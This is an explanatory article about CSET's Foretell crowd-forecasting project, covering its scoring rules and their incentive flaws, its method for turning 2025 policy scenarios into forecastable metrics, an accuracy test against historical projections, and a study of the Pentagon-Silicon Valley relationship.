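# CSET Foretell: a crowd-forecasting project on AI and technology policy

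## What Foretell was and how its forecasters were scored

Foretell was a public website on which volunteers forecast trends in artificial intelligence (AI), semiconductors and US-China relations. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, opened it as a pilot in June 2020. In January 2022 it became part of INFER, a forecasting programme at ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that works on intelligence and security. RAND, a policy research organisation, took over the programme in 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The initiative has since closed, leaving a read-only archive.

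Foretell used crowd forecasting, in which many people estimate the probability of the same event and software combines their estimates. ARLIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting* gives an example in which three people put the chance that the 2022 Olympics will be cancelled at 80, 65 and 90 percent, and the crowd forecast is the average, about 78 percent. People err in different directions, so their mistakes partly offset each other.

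Much of the modern evidence for crowd forecasting comes from Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, paid for it. Research teams competed to estimate the likelihood of geopolitical events between a month and a year ahead. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers, trained them to forecast and aggregated their judgments, according to *Future Indices*, CSET's first report on Foretell (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020). The best 1 to 2 percent of its forecasters became known as superforecasters. According to *The Making of a Top Forecaster* (Pineda, 2020), they consistently did better than intelligence analysts with access to classified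 information.

A tournament like ACE needs questions whose answers nobody can dispute afterwards. Tetlock, Mellers and J. Peter Scoblic observed that "the specificity required to make questions rigorously resolvable precludes asking 'big' questions". An official may want to know whether the United States is sliding into a cold war with China, but a tournament question has to be narrower, such as whether Chinese forces will fire on another country's vessel in the South China Sea by 30 September. The answer bears on the larger question but doesn't settle it. Tetlock proposed asking clusters of small questions whose answers together make one side of a large debate more likely to be right, and Page and colleagues describe Foretell as a simplified version of that proposal.

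Michael Page, Catherine Aiken and Dewey Murdick built the project at CSET. Cultivate Labs, a company whose software also runs the public site Good Judgment Open, supplied the platform and helped recruit forecasters. By October 2020 about 1,000 people had registered, most of them graduate students in relevant fields, but far fewer were active. In November, Pineda, who worked at Cultivate, counted just over 500 people with a score. The table for the first season, which closed on 31 March 2021, ranks only 152, presumably because it required a minimum level of activity. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's records list 397 forecasters for the second season, which ran to the end of 2021. CSET also had a group of "Pro Forecasters" for that season.

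*Introducing Foretell* (2020), CSET's launch post, invited participants to forecast metrics (measurable quantities or events with a horizon of three to 18 months) and to propose new ones. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive includes questions on how many American job postings between July and September 2020 would require machine-learning skills, and what percentage of news articles about facial recognition would have a negative framing. Another question was whether the US government would add the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to the Entity List, its register of foreign firms under export restrictions, by 14 October.

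### A question from publication to score

One early question was how much the United States and China would trade in goods in 2020. CSET published it with historical figures so that forecasters could see the trend before making their predictions. Forecasters answered questions about quantities by dividing 100 percent among several ranges of possible values, and yes/no questions by giving a single probability.

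Forecasters could then revise their forecasts whenever they liked. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), written for the successor site on the same software, sets out the rules. Only the last forecast of a day counted towards the score, and it stood until the forecaster replaced it. Nobody could delete a forecast or withdraw from a question, so people who lost interest were still scored on their last forecast. By 2024, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), forecasters could withdraw from a question and no longer be scored on it from then on. The crowd forecast was at first the simple mean of everyone's current forecasts, and the organisers planned to give more weight later to people with good records.

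The staff resolved each question, meaning they officially determined how it had turned out. They had usually named an authoritative data source in advance, and they had sole discretion in borderline cases. The trade question closed on 5 February 2021, and everyone who had forecast on it received a score.

### The scoring rule

The starting point is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast summed over the possible answers:

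$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{c} (f_c - o_c)^2$$

Here $f_c$ is the probability the forecaster gave to answer $c$, and $o_c$ is 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. If a yes/no question resolves yes, a forecast of 80 percent for yes scores $(0.8-1)^2 + (0.2-0)^2 = 0.08$, and a forecast of 60 percent scores 0.32. If it resolves no, the 80 percent forecast scores 1.28. The worst possible score is 2, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.5.

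The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is $q$ and reports $p$ expects a score of $2[q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2]$, which is smallest when $p = q$.

A raw Brier score cannot tell a poor forecaster from a hard question, so the leaderboard used a relative Brier score, which Cultivate has also named the Accuracy Score and Net Brier Points. The exact formula appears in Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, whose authors ran tournaments on Cultivate's software. For each day on which a forecaster has a standing forecast, the software takes that day's Brier score and subtracts the median score of everyone forecasting the question that day. It adds up these differences and divides by the number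 of days the question was open:

$$\text{Relative Brier} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(\text{Brier}_t - \text{median}_t\right)$$

If the median forecast was 60 percent throughout, and a forecaster who said 80 percent from the first day saw the event happen, that forecaster's score was $0.08 - 0.32 = -0.24$. A negative score was better than the median. Someone who joined halfway through at 80 percent would score half as much, $-0.12$, because the missing days counted as zero. A person's place on the leaderboard depended on the sum of their scores over all questions.

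Schuler and colleagues found an oddity in how the scoring treats time. It rewards being right early more than being right late, as it should, but it also penalizes being wrong early more than being equally wrong late, even though later forecasters have more information.

The plain Brier score treats each answer separately, so on a range question, a forecaster who put all their probability on the range next to the true one would score 2, the same as one who put it all on the range at the far end. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation of the statistical software package scoringrules, notes that one could argue for counting the distance between categories when they have an order. The formula that Schuler and colleagues give has no term for order, though Foretell may have applied a separate correction to its range questions.

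### The first winners

In November 2020, with 20 questions scored, Pineda asked several of the top 1 to 2 percent of forecasters how they worked. They said they started with the record of similar cases or the trend in the data, then adjusted for the particulars of the case. They also updated often, mostly by small amounts. Nuño Sempere, then first on the leaderboard, revised about once a week, with many changes of under 5 percent and a couple of more than 10. Both habits match earlier research on good forecasters. None of those interviewed was an expert in the subjects of the questions, and two had never actively practised probabilistic forecasting before. Pineda did not ask the lowest-ranked forecasters whether they had the same habits, so the interviews can't show that the habits led to better scores.

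Sempere also forecast on a team, Samotsvety, with Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland. Each week they picked two questions, researched them separately, and argued about them for an hour on Sunday. The team reports a relative score of -0.912 for the 2020 season, against -0.062 for the runner-up. In 2021 it scored -3.259, the next team -0.889 and the Pro Forecasters -0.267, and its members took four of the top five individual places. The margins were wide in both seasons, but if team scores accumulated over questions as individual scores did, they reflect how much each team forecast as well as how accurate it was.

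### What the points encouraged

The sharpest criticism of Foretell's scoring came from Sempere and Lawsen (2021), one of whom was at the top of its leaderboard. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* argued that Foretell, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, another public forecasting site, all gave forecasters reasons to do things the organisers did not want. Ben Roesch, one of Cultivate's developers, had answered an earlier version of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some of the objections apply to Foretell more than others.

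The complaint that scoring rewards forecasters for choosing easy questions mostly does not apply to Foretell. On a site that ranks people by their average Brier score, a forecaster averaging 0.18 should avoid every question whose true probability lies between 10 and 90 percent. Even if they know that probability exactly, they should expect an honest answer to worsen their average. Foretell instead added up scores relative to the crowd, so forecasters were not penalised for choosing questions that everyone found hard. Sempere and Lawsen accept that the problem disappears under such a sum. Roesch made the same defence, saying that people gain by forecasting where they can improve on the crowd, which is what the organisers want. He later granted that some edge cases remained, but said that getting people to forecast at all was "a much, much bigger problem". The first season's table lists only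 152 names, which supports his point about participation.

Whether forecasters could gain by copying the crowd depends on what the formula subtracts from their scores. Roesch thought copying was pointless because a person who skips a question gets the same zero. Sempere and Lawsen offer a proof that copying helps, but for a rule that subtracts the *mean* of the other forecasters' scores. Suppose two people forecast 20 and 80 percent for an event that happens. Their scores are 1.28 and 0.08, with a mean of 0.68, while their average forecast of 50 percent would score 0.5. Someone who copied that average would get -0.18, which is better than zero because lower scores are better.

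The proof does not hold under the median rule. On a yes/no question, the median forecast receives the median score, so copying it earns exactly zero, as Roesch said. But the crowd forecast on the site was a mean, and copying it gained points in expectation only on questions where the true probability was closer to the mean than to the median. Sempere and Lawsen add that copying makes the crowd forecast slower to change, because copiers rarely come back to update.

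The objection about sharing information applies fully to Foretell. CSET hoped to learn from the written rationales as well as the numbers, but a forecaster who explains a good idea gives it to rivals, and the score measures only performance relative to those rivals. Lifland, who forecast on Foretell and two other sites, writes in *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* that when he shared his reasoning the community moved towards his prediction, "so it was better to be silent". Roesch agreed that the incentive was real but pointed out that forecasts stay visible, so nobody can argue for one outcome in the comments and secretly bet on another. That is a decent answer to the worry about deliberate deception, but it does little about silence, because a number alone doesn't explain why a good forecaster chose it.

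Rewards for the top places create a different temptation, because a forecaster who cares only about finishing first should take risks. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament with Metaculus's scoring rule, in which a forecaster who knew the true distributions finished in the top three 13.5 percent of the time by reporting them honestly. Misstating the spread on two of the questions raised that to 17.3 percent. Roesch wrote that the danger "regularly concerns me", and that Cultivate had tried awarding prizes by a lottery weighted by score, which seemed to help somewhat. He also wondered whether a little overconfidence might help, since crowd forecasts are often too timid, but he conceded that this was speculation. The temptation was probably modest on Foretell, because the gain from distorting a single question in the simulations shrank a great deal after about ten questions,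 and Foretell had scored twice that many by its first November.

The most technical objection is also the most damaging, and Roesch's comments do not deal with it. The formula divides by the number of days the question was *actually* open. When an event happens early the question closes early, and the few forecasts made by then count in full. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of an event with a 10 percent chance of happening at the two-week mark. Otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves no. A forecaster reports $p$ for the first two weeks and zero after that. If the event happens, those two weeks are the whole life of the question. If it doesn't, they are 2 weeks out of 52. The expected penalty is therefore proportional to

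$$0.1\,(1-p)^2 + 0.9 \cdot \tfrac{2}{52}\, p^2$$

which is smallest at $p \approx 0.74$. Someone who believes 10 percent does best by saying 74. Shrink the window to one day in a two-year question and a true belief of 1 percent calls for a report of about 88 percent. (The paper prints 99.86 percent, having entered the 1 percent into its formula as 1.) The rule built on the proper Brier score is thus not itself proper. The cure is simple: divide by the number of days the question was *scheduled* to be open. Good Judgment's staff told Sempere and Lawsen that they had pointed out the same flaw during the ACE tournament, and that the other participants had voted against fixing it.

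Yagudin, a leading Foretell forecaster, had noticed something similar. Under a question on whether the government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025, he wrote that he would get "a lot of points" if the answer was yes, while a no would probably come only years later, when he would have stopped caring about his Foretell predictions.

How much this distorted Foretell's output depends on the type of question. It can affect a question like "Will the United States add SMIC to the Entity List by 14 October?", because a yes can come on any day and end the question. Questions about the year's total trade with China avoid the problem, because that figure is published on a schedule regardless of its value. All the metrics in the scenario index that Page and colleagues published in October 2020 were scheduled figures of this kind, such as trade, visas, defence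 contracts and job postings.

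## Turning scenarios of 2025 into numbers a crowd could forecast

In October 2020 Page and colleagues published a five-step method for connecting small, forecastable questions to the large ones that officials ask. It starts from a scenario, a broad description of how the policy environment might look in three to seven years. The analyst first breaks the scenario into predictors, nearer-term trends that would suggest it is developing, and then finds one or more metrics for each predictor. The third step is to collect each metric's past values and ask the crowd to forecast its future ones. The analyst then measures how far the crowd expects each metric to depart from its past trend, and finally combines the results.

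### Three worlds and a missing fourth

Aiken and Page (2020) had already written the scenarios in June, in *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*. They considered two uncertainties, US-China tensions and the fortunes of the AI industry, each of which could rise or fall, and described three of the four combinations.

In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise and the AI industry declines. The world economy deteriorates through 2021 and doesn't recover, the American and Chinese economies separate almost completely, and defence funding grows while private funding for speculative AI work disappears. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions ease and AI booms. Companies that began hiring remotely during the pandemic continue to do so and build global workforces. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions rise but AI still booms, so the government's security concerns repeatedly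 conflict with the industry's demand for foreign talent and trade.

Aiken and Page left out the scenario in which both tensions and the AI industry subside because they thought its most likely cause was an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and investment in AI that would make AI matter less to security policy. The October brief instead attributed the omission to expert advice that this combination was unlikely.

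They then worked backwards to predictors, the signs that should appear within three to 18 months if the world were heading towards each scenario. The predictors for the first two scenarios are largely opposites, so a single metric could be evidence for one and against the other. They had no metric for some predictors, such as "increasing public interest in automation", for which the post contains only a request for suggestions.

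The October brief used 11 metrics grouped under five predictors. Four of the metrics were proxies for US-China tensions: the volume of goods trade, the share of O visas (for people of extraordinary ability, their assistants and their families) going to Chinese nationals, the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China, and how often Japan scrambled fighters against Chinese military aircraft.

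### Measuring departure from the trend

For each metric CSET calculated a historical projection, using a formula called exponential smoothing that extends the past trend and gives recent values more weight than old ones. The formula also produces a 95 percent confidence interval, the range in which the next value should nearly always fall if the past is a good guide. The trend departure compares a forecast, or an actual value, with this baseline:

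$$\text{trend departure} = \frac{\text{value} - \text{projection}}{\text{width of the 95 percent interval}}$$

For US-China goods trade in 2020, the projection was $635 billion and the interval was $151 billion wide. The crowd's mean forecast was $510 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion.

$$\text{forecast departure} = \frac{510 - 635}{151} \approx -0.8 \qquad \text{actual departure} = \frac{560 - 635}{151} \approx -0.5$$

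The crowd's error is 0.3, the difference between the departure it forecast and the actual departure. The projection's error is 0.5, the size of the actual departure, because the projection always amounts to a forecast of zero departure.

Dividing the gap between a value and its projection by the width of the projection's interval puts steady and erratic metrics on one scale. In 2019 trade was $109 billion below its projection and the interval was $71 billion wide, so the departure was 1.5. That surprise made the record more erratic and widened the later intervals. The crowd's forecast of $505 billion for 2021 was $142 billion below the projection, a larger gap in dollars, but the interval had grown to $156 billion, so the departure was only 0.9.

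A departure measures a change in pace, which readers can easily mistake for a change in direction. The brief lists the 2021 forecast under "Decreasing U.S.-China trade" because the crowd expected trade to rise more slowly than projected, from $491 billion in 2020 to $505 billion. Similarly, an industry that was already growing quickly could keep growing at the same pace and have a departure of zero.

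To get a figure for US-China tensions, Page and colleagues turned each metric so that a positive number meant more tension and took the average. Trade scored 0.9, visas 1.1, public opinion 0.5 and the Japanese flights 0:

$$\frac{0.9 + 1.1 + 0.5 + 0}{4} \approx 0.6$$

An analyst who thinks trade matters most could give it half the weight, the Japanese flights a tenth, and visas and opinion a fifth each, which gives a result of 0.8. The method does not determine the weights. The brief does not calculate a total for each scenario because a second round of averaging would magnify the errors from choosing and weighting predictors.

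The other predictors gave weaker signals, except for remote technology work, which scored 5.2. Defence Department investment in AI research and commercial investment each scored 0.2, and skilled migration scored -0.3. Page and colleagues concluded that Virtually Integrated was losing ground and that the other two scenarios were in a "close battle", with commercial investment mildly favouring Tense Economic-Security Balance.

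The largest number in the index, the 5.2, could never be checked against an outcome. It came from a question about the share of software engineering jobs that would allow remote work in early 2021. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of software engineer job postings* (2020), the staff later voided that question because on 20 October they had added a wrong figure for the previous quarter to the graph that forecasters saw, 11.6 percent instead of 8.4 percent. The error probably didn't produce the 5.2, since Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) dates the brief's release to the Monday of that week, the 19th.

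In December 2020, CSET used the same design in a post by Saif Khan and Page that described four futures for the semiconductor industry. The two predictors were China's access to foreign chips and to foreign chipmaking equipment. With both, China would keep importing chips while building up its own production. With chips but no equipment, it would stay dependent on imports. Access to equipment alone would push it to make its own chips, largely with older technology. With neither, it would lose access to advanced chips, and the world's supply chains would split in two. Seven metrics covered the two predictors, including Chinese chip imports and the share of the top five equipment makers' revenue that came from China. This structure is tighter than that of the 2025 scenarios because the predictors define the four outcomes, so the analyst doesn't have to judge separately which trends point to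 which world.

### The test on 16 metrics

In March 2021 CSET checked the method against the 16 metrics that had resolved. The crowd's mean error was 0.28 and the projection's was 0.54. The crowd did better on nine metrics and the projection on two. The other five were ties, meaning the errors differed by less than 0.1.

Half of the metrics concerned AI directly:

| Metric | Actual departure | Crowd's forecast | Projection error | Crowd error |
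|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of AI publications to job postings | -0.9 | -0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Negative framing of facial recognition in news | -0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| AI publications | -0.4 | -0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Funding for facial recognition companies | -0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Defence Department AI contracts | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Defence Department AI grants | -0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
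| Jobs requiring machine-learning skills | -0.2 | -0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Computer vision's share of papers | 0.0 | -0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The first row of CSET's table lists a projection error of 0.5, but CSET's formula gives 0.9. Using 0.9 also reproduces the published mean of 0.54.

The crowd forecast AI publications and machine-learning jobs almost exactly. It correctly predicted that publications would fall relative to jobs but underestimated by how much. For computer vision, it expected a fall that didn't happen, and the projection was more accurate.

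Both facial recognition forecasts were wrong. Forecasters expected funding for the companies and hostile press coverage to stay roughly on trend, but both declined. CSET found these errors informative because they showed where conventional wisdom was wrong. They count as ties in the tally, however, because a crowd that expects the trend to continue makes the same mistake as the projection. The method can therefore identify a departure from the trend only if forecasters expect one.

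The scale can assign a small error to a forecast that is far off, as in the row on AI grants. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI grants* (2021), the crowd's mean forecast was $94.6 million, more than twice the actual figure of $41.3 million. The error was only 0.3, presumably because past grants had varied so much that the interval was very wide.

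The crowd's average error on the eight AI metrics was about 0.26, compared with about 0.39 for the projection. On the other eight, which included trade, visas and remote work, the crowd's error was roughly 0.28 and the projection's roughly 0.70. The crowd was about equally accurate on both halves, and most of its advantage came from non-AI metrics on which the projection did badly.

The crowd also leads in a second version of the results, the copy of CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* on the centre's website. This version has errors of 0.34 and 0.56, with eight wins for the crowd, three losses and five ties. It lists Defence Department contracts among the worst misses, with spending below the projection. The contracts question officially resolved only on 26 April, a month after the post, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will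 the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2020). The most likely explanation is that CSET corrected the contracts figure, since changing that one metric from a loss to a win turns the first tally into the second.

### How much the crowd's lead is worth

The baseline was easy to beat in 2020 because it extended past values forward, and none of those values reflected a pandemic. The forecasters were living through one. Since the formula divides by the full width of the interval, any departure beyond 0.5 lies outside it. About one metric in 20 should fall outside, but at least five of the 16 did, and two more were at the edge. Beating this projection shows that people noticed the pandemic and had some idea which way it would push the numbers. Comparing their forecasts with those of an analyst who had a spreadsheet and the latest monthly data would have been a harder test.

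About a third of the crowd's total advantage over the projection comes from one metric, remote software jobs in the third quarter of 2020, where the projection's error was 1.6 and the crowd's was 0.1. Without that metric, the crowd's error is still lower, at about 0.28 compared with 0.47 for the projection. Removing Chinese visas and news about privacy and security as well leaves errors of about 0.25 for the crowd and 0.35 for the projection. The metrics also overlap, so AI publications, machine-learning jobs and the ratio between the two can't count as three independent successes.

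Some forecasters also had part of the information they were asked to predict. The question on remote jobs was open from 17 August to 23 September, during the quarter it asked about. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will total U.S. trade volume with China* (2020) gave forecasters the total for January to July, $280 billion. At that pace the year would have ended at $480 billion. The crowd's forecast of $510 billion was closer to the actual $560 billion than either that estimate or the projection, so on trade at least, the forecasters did more than extrapolate from the first seven months.

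Partial data didn't always help forecasters. *How much funding will private U.S. tech companies raise* (2020), a question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, covered July to December and stayed open until 7 December. Forecasters could see on the page that companies had raised $30.2 billion in the first three months, but they gave only a 21 percent chance to the correct range, $40 billion to $60 billion. This was one of the two metrics on which the projection beat the crowd's forecast.

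CSET acknowledged that late forecasts and the small sample were problems. For the questions most at risk from late forecasts, it recalculated the crowd forecast at an earlier date and found no material difference. It also decided to close future questions before the period they covered began. These steps are a reasonable response to the late forecasts, but they don't fix the weak baseline, because the earlier forecasts also came after the pandemic had started.

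### The 2025 scenarios seen from 2026

Trade in 2021 offers a cleaner comparison, because the crowd made its forecast in October 2020, before the year began, and the projection by then included some data from the trade war. The crowd expected $505 billion and the projection was $647 billion. American goods exports to China came to $151.1 billion (U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2022), and *US trade deficit hit a record in 2021 as China gap widens* (Jennings, 2022) reported a goods deficit of $355.3 billion. Together these Census Bureau figures make total trade about $657 billion, so the projection was $10 billion too low and the crowd's forecast $152 billion too low. Measured as a trend departure, the crowd's error is about 1.0, larger than on any of the 16 metrics in the March test.

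The crowd mostly did not correct its forecast in the five months before the question closed on 1 March 2021. At closing, forecasters gave a 9 percent chance to the range above $640 billion, according to the archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The question page had shown 2020 on pace for $498 billion, and forecasters seem to have stayed close to that number. Americans then bought large quantities of Chinese goods as they came out of the shutdowns.

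Other forecasts from the same months erred in the same direction. The crowd gave an 8 percent chance that Chinese chip imports would pass $380 billion in 2021 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports*, 2020), an 11 percent chance that machine-learning job postings would exceed 54,000 in early 2021 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *How many postings for U.S. jobs requiring machine learning skills*, 2020), and an 18 percent chance that the five largest technology companies would take in more than $590 billion in the first half of that year (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *What will the combined revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, and Microsoft*, 2020). All three happened. Forecasters apparently expected the pandemic's economic damage to last longer than it did. Averaging several metrics into an index does not remove a shared error like this,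 because averaging cancels only independent errors.

The trade boom also exposes a weakness in the choice of metrics, because trade in 2021 reflected consumer demand at least as much as politics. By the brief's logic, trade's return to its projected course meant that tension had not increased, but American opinion of China was getting worse. In 2022, more than 80 percent of Americans had an unfavourable view of China, a result the crowd had given a 14 percent chance in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. residents will have an unfavorable view of China* (2020). Pew Research Center's *Americans Remain Critical of China* (2024) still found 81 percent two years later.

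By 2025 the tension had also affected trade. American imports from China fell by nearly 30 percent that year and exports to China by about 26 percent, which Cal State Fullerton (2026) calls a "broad-based economic decoupling". The report's figures imply total goods trade of a little over $400 billion, far below what the crowd had expected for 2021. In December, fighters from a Chinese aircraft carrier intermittently aimed their radar at Japanese F-15s, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense (2026). Meanwhile, the AI industry flourished.

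Of the three scenarios, Tense Economic-Security Balance is the closest to the real 2025, which had high tension and a booming AI industry, although the decoupling was part of Domestic & Securitized and the lasting growth of remote hiring was part of Virtually Integrated. Domestic & Securitized also included a depressed economy and an AI industry short of private money, and 2025 had neither.

The October 2020 brief correctly forecast rising tensions, which made the Virtually Integrated scenario less likely. This was the easier half of the problem, because the trade war was already two years old and some of the commentators whom Page and colleagues cite were predicting a cold war. Choosing between the remaining two scenarios depended on the AI industry, where the brief reported a departure of 0.2 in favour of the scenario that came closest to what happened. That was too small for an official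 to act on, and when CSET sorted departures into categories five months later, it classed anything under 0.3 as no departure. By mid-2021, the published figures for jobs and revenue showed a stronger industry than the crowd had forecast.

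## Putting an expert dispute to the crowd: the Pentagon and Silicon Valley

CSET's analysts chose the predictors and metrics for the 2025 scenarios themselves, so the resulting index was useful only to an official who agreed with their choices. In CSET's second method, experts chose what mattered and the crowd supplied the forecasts. *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021) describes a trial of this method on the single question of how the relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley would change over the next five years.

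The dispute went back to 2018, when Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance. Hundreds of employees signed an open letter against the work and several resigned, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Google decided not to renew the contract. By 2021 experts disagreed about how deep the rift between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley was and whether it was closing. Page wanted to find the specific predictions behind that disagreement and ask the crowd about them.

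### From interviews to 19 metrics

Page started with a list of people with informed and differing views, then used Elicit, a research assistant built on the language model GPT-3, to find others like them. Participants included current or former staff of the Defense Department, Google, Palantir, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two, including Aiken, were CSET researchers.

In the interviews, Page asked what a better or worse relationship would look like. The answers produced two *outcome measures*: transactions (contracts between the department and technology companies) and personnel (the department's access to the companies' talent). Page also asked people to imagine that in five years the relationship had turned out better or worse than they expected, and to give the most likely reasons. Those answers produced six *factors*: Chinese military aggression, Chinese technological capabilities, the strength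 of the American technology sector, political polarisation, distrust of the military and government, and protests in Silicon Valley.

Forecasters could not predict any of these factors directly, so Page picked 19 metrics to stand in for them. Four were for Chinese aggression, including the chance that Chinese forces would fire on another country's vessel in the South China Sea. Only one was for protests, the chance that employees of a large technology company would organise against its defence work within a year. A seventh factor, general geopolitical threats, was dropped when the methodology of the index used to measure it changed.

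Seventeen stakeholders then completed a survey on where they expected the relationship to go, how a rise or fall in each factor would affect it, and what they forecast for each metric. They gave probabilities for yes/no events and, for most trends, chose one of five bands around the historical projection. The "on trend" band ran from the 35th to the 65th percentile of the projection's range, and "above trend" from the 65th to the 90th. Page averaged the midpoints of the chosen bands. For example, one "on trend" answer (the 50th percentile) and one "above trend" answer (the 78th) gave the 64th percentile, which corresponds to a particular value of the metric. Using bands made the survey quick but tied the stakeholders' figures to the projection.

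The crowd entered exact figures. Page published the questions on Foretell between 17 August and 8 September 2021. By 4 November, the date of the report's figures, 382 people had made more than 2,700 forecasts.

### Two kinds of disagreement

Ten of the 17 stakeholders expected the relationship to improve, five expected it to stay the same, and two expected it to get worse. Page compared the ten with the other seven, looking for two kinds of disagreement.

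A *forecast disagreement* is about what will happen. The hopeful group expected 28 percent of Americans to have low confidence in the military in 2024, and the less hopeful group expected 31 percent. A *factor disagreement* is about how a development would affect the relationship, and people can have one even when their forecasts match. Four stakeholders, all in the hopeful group, thought a stronger technology sector would bring the two sides closer, while five thought it would drive them apart.

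The crowd could help only with forecast disagreements. The two groups' forecasts differed by a statistically significant amount on three metrics, and on all three the crowd was closer to the less hopeful group:

| Metric | Hopeful group (10) | Less hopeful group (7) | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in the military, 2024 | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Revenue of the five largest technology companies, year to mid-2024 | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
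| The same companies' defence contracts, year to mid-2024 | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

Some of the crowd's forecasts were optimistic. It gave a 25 percent chance of an employee protest, compared with an average of 46 percent among the stakeholders (38 percent in the hopeful group and 56 in the other). Most stakeholders thought protests would hurt the relationship, so the crowd's lower forecast was a good sign. The crowd also expected more successful prototypes than either group did from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology.

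On protests, the crowd sided with neither group, and its forecast was below both. The forecast was also more useful there than on the metrics where the groups differed by a few points. According to Page and Aiken (2021), in *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship?*, individual stakeholders' estimates ran from 8 to 95 percent. An official who had heard only the 95 percent estimate would learn a lot from finding out that more than a hundred forecasts averaged 25 percent.

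The survey also ruled out a plausible explanation of the dispute, that the two sides expected different levels of Chinese military aggression. Stakeholders considered such aggression the most important factor, and 82 percent thought more of it would improve the relationship. If this explained the dispute, the hopeful group should have expected more aggression. But forecasts on two of the four metrics did not correlate with hopefulness, and on a third, the chance that China would seize an island or reef held by Taiwan, the hopeful group gave a lower figure, 13 percent against 21.

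### What the crowd could settle

With only 17 people and 19 metrics, some differences could easily be due to chance. If the groups did not differ on any metric, 19 independent tests at the usual 5 percent level would produce about one significant result on average, and three or more about 7 percent of the time. The tests weren't independent, because the same people answered every question, and this makes a cluster of false positives more likely. For military confidence and revenue, the correlation between a stakeholder's forecast and overall outlook was about 0.5 in size, which with 17 people only just passes the threshold for significance at that level.

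The correlation for defence contracts was stronger, at 0.7, but it shows only that people's expectations were consistent, not why they were hopeful. Contracts are one of the two things the stakeholders meant by a good relationship, so people who expected the relationship to improve would naturally expect more contracts.

Revenue has a different problem, which is that stakeholders disagreed about what it meant for the relationship. Five of them thought a stronger technology sector would damage the relationship, so for them the crowd's lower revenue forecast was a reason for optimism. Page therefore drew no conclusion from revenue. That leaves confidence in the military as the only one of the three factors that could help explain the split and had an agreed meaning.

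The measure of military confidence may also have changed during the study. Page and Aiken's August post gives the stakeholders' forecast as 19 percent, for a survey question with only one or two past results. The December report gives 29 percent and uses a Gallup series that goes back decades. Its notes explain why the geopolitical index was removed but do not mention a change to the confidence measure.

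The crowd sometimes had newer information too. It expected private technology companies to raise $239 billion in the year to mid-2024, while the stakeholders expected $183 billion. After the survey but before the crowd made its forecasts, new figures showed funding up 25 percent on the previous quarter. Page acknowledged that this probably raised the crowd's number, so the gap is weak evidence of whose judgment was better.

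Above all, the crowd's agreement with one group shows which group is right only if the crowd is accurate. Page relied on the record of crowd forecasting in the ACE tournament, whose questions looked no more than a year ahead, while many of the questions here looked almost three years ahead. Page accordingly gave the modest advice that stakeholders should adjust their views more when the forecasting method is more credible and when they are less sure of those views. Someone who thought a shooting in the South China Sea more likely than not, when most others thought it unlikely, should at least reconsider.

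Page also argued that the exercise was worthwhile even for people who didn't trust the crowd, because it leaves a record of what people expected. People tend to think after the fact that they saw events coming. The jump in technology funding was well above what any stakeholder had expected, and without written forecasts they might not have noticed that it was a surprise. This is a good argument for writing forecasts down, but it applies equally to a survey with no crowd.

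Several stakeholders named influences that Page could not turn into metrics, including the Pentagon's culture, AI regulation and the obstacles for companies new to defence contracting. Page's answer was to combine forecasts with qualitative methods such as scenario planning. That is sensible, but the crowd could still be right about all 19 metrics while an unmeasured influence determined the outcome.

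### The proposal for conditional forecasts

Page's main proposal for improving the method was to add *conditional forecasts*, which estimate what will happen if a government adopts a policy and if it does not. Suppose officials disagree about whether to double the Defense Innovation Unit's budget. The crowd could forecast how many of the unit's prototypes would lead to large purchases with and without the increase. The difference between the two forecasts is the crowd's estimate of the policy's effect, which bears directly on the officials' decision.

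Conditional forecasts could also address factor disagreements, which the study had left to the stakeholders' opinions. Comparing forecasts of the value of defence contracts if technology revenue were high and if it were low would partly answer whether a stronger technology sector helps the relationship, but nobody asked the crowd for those forecasts.

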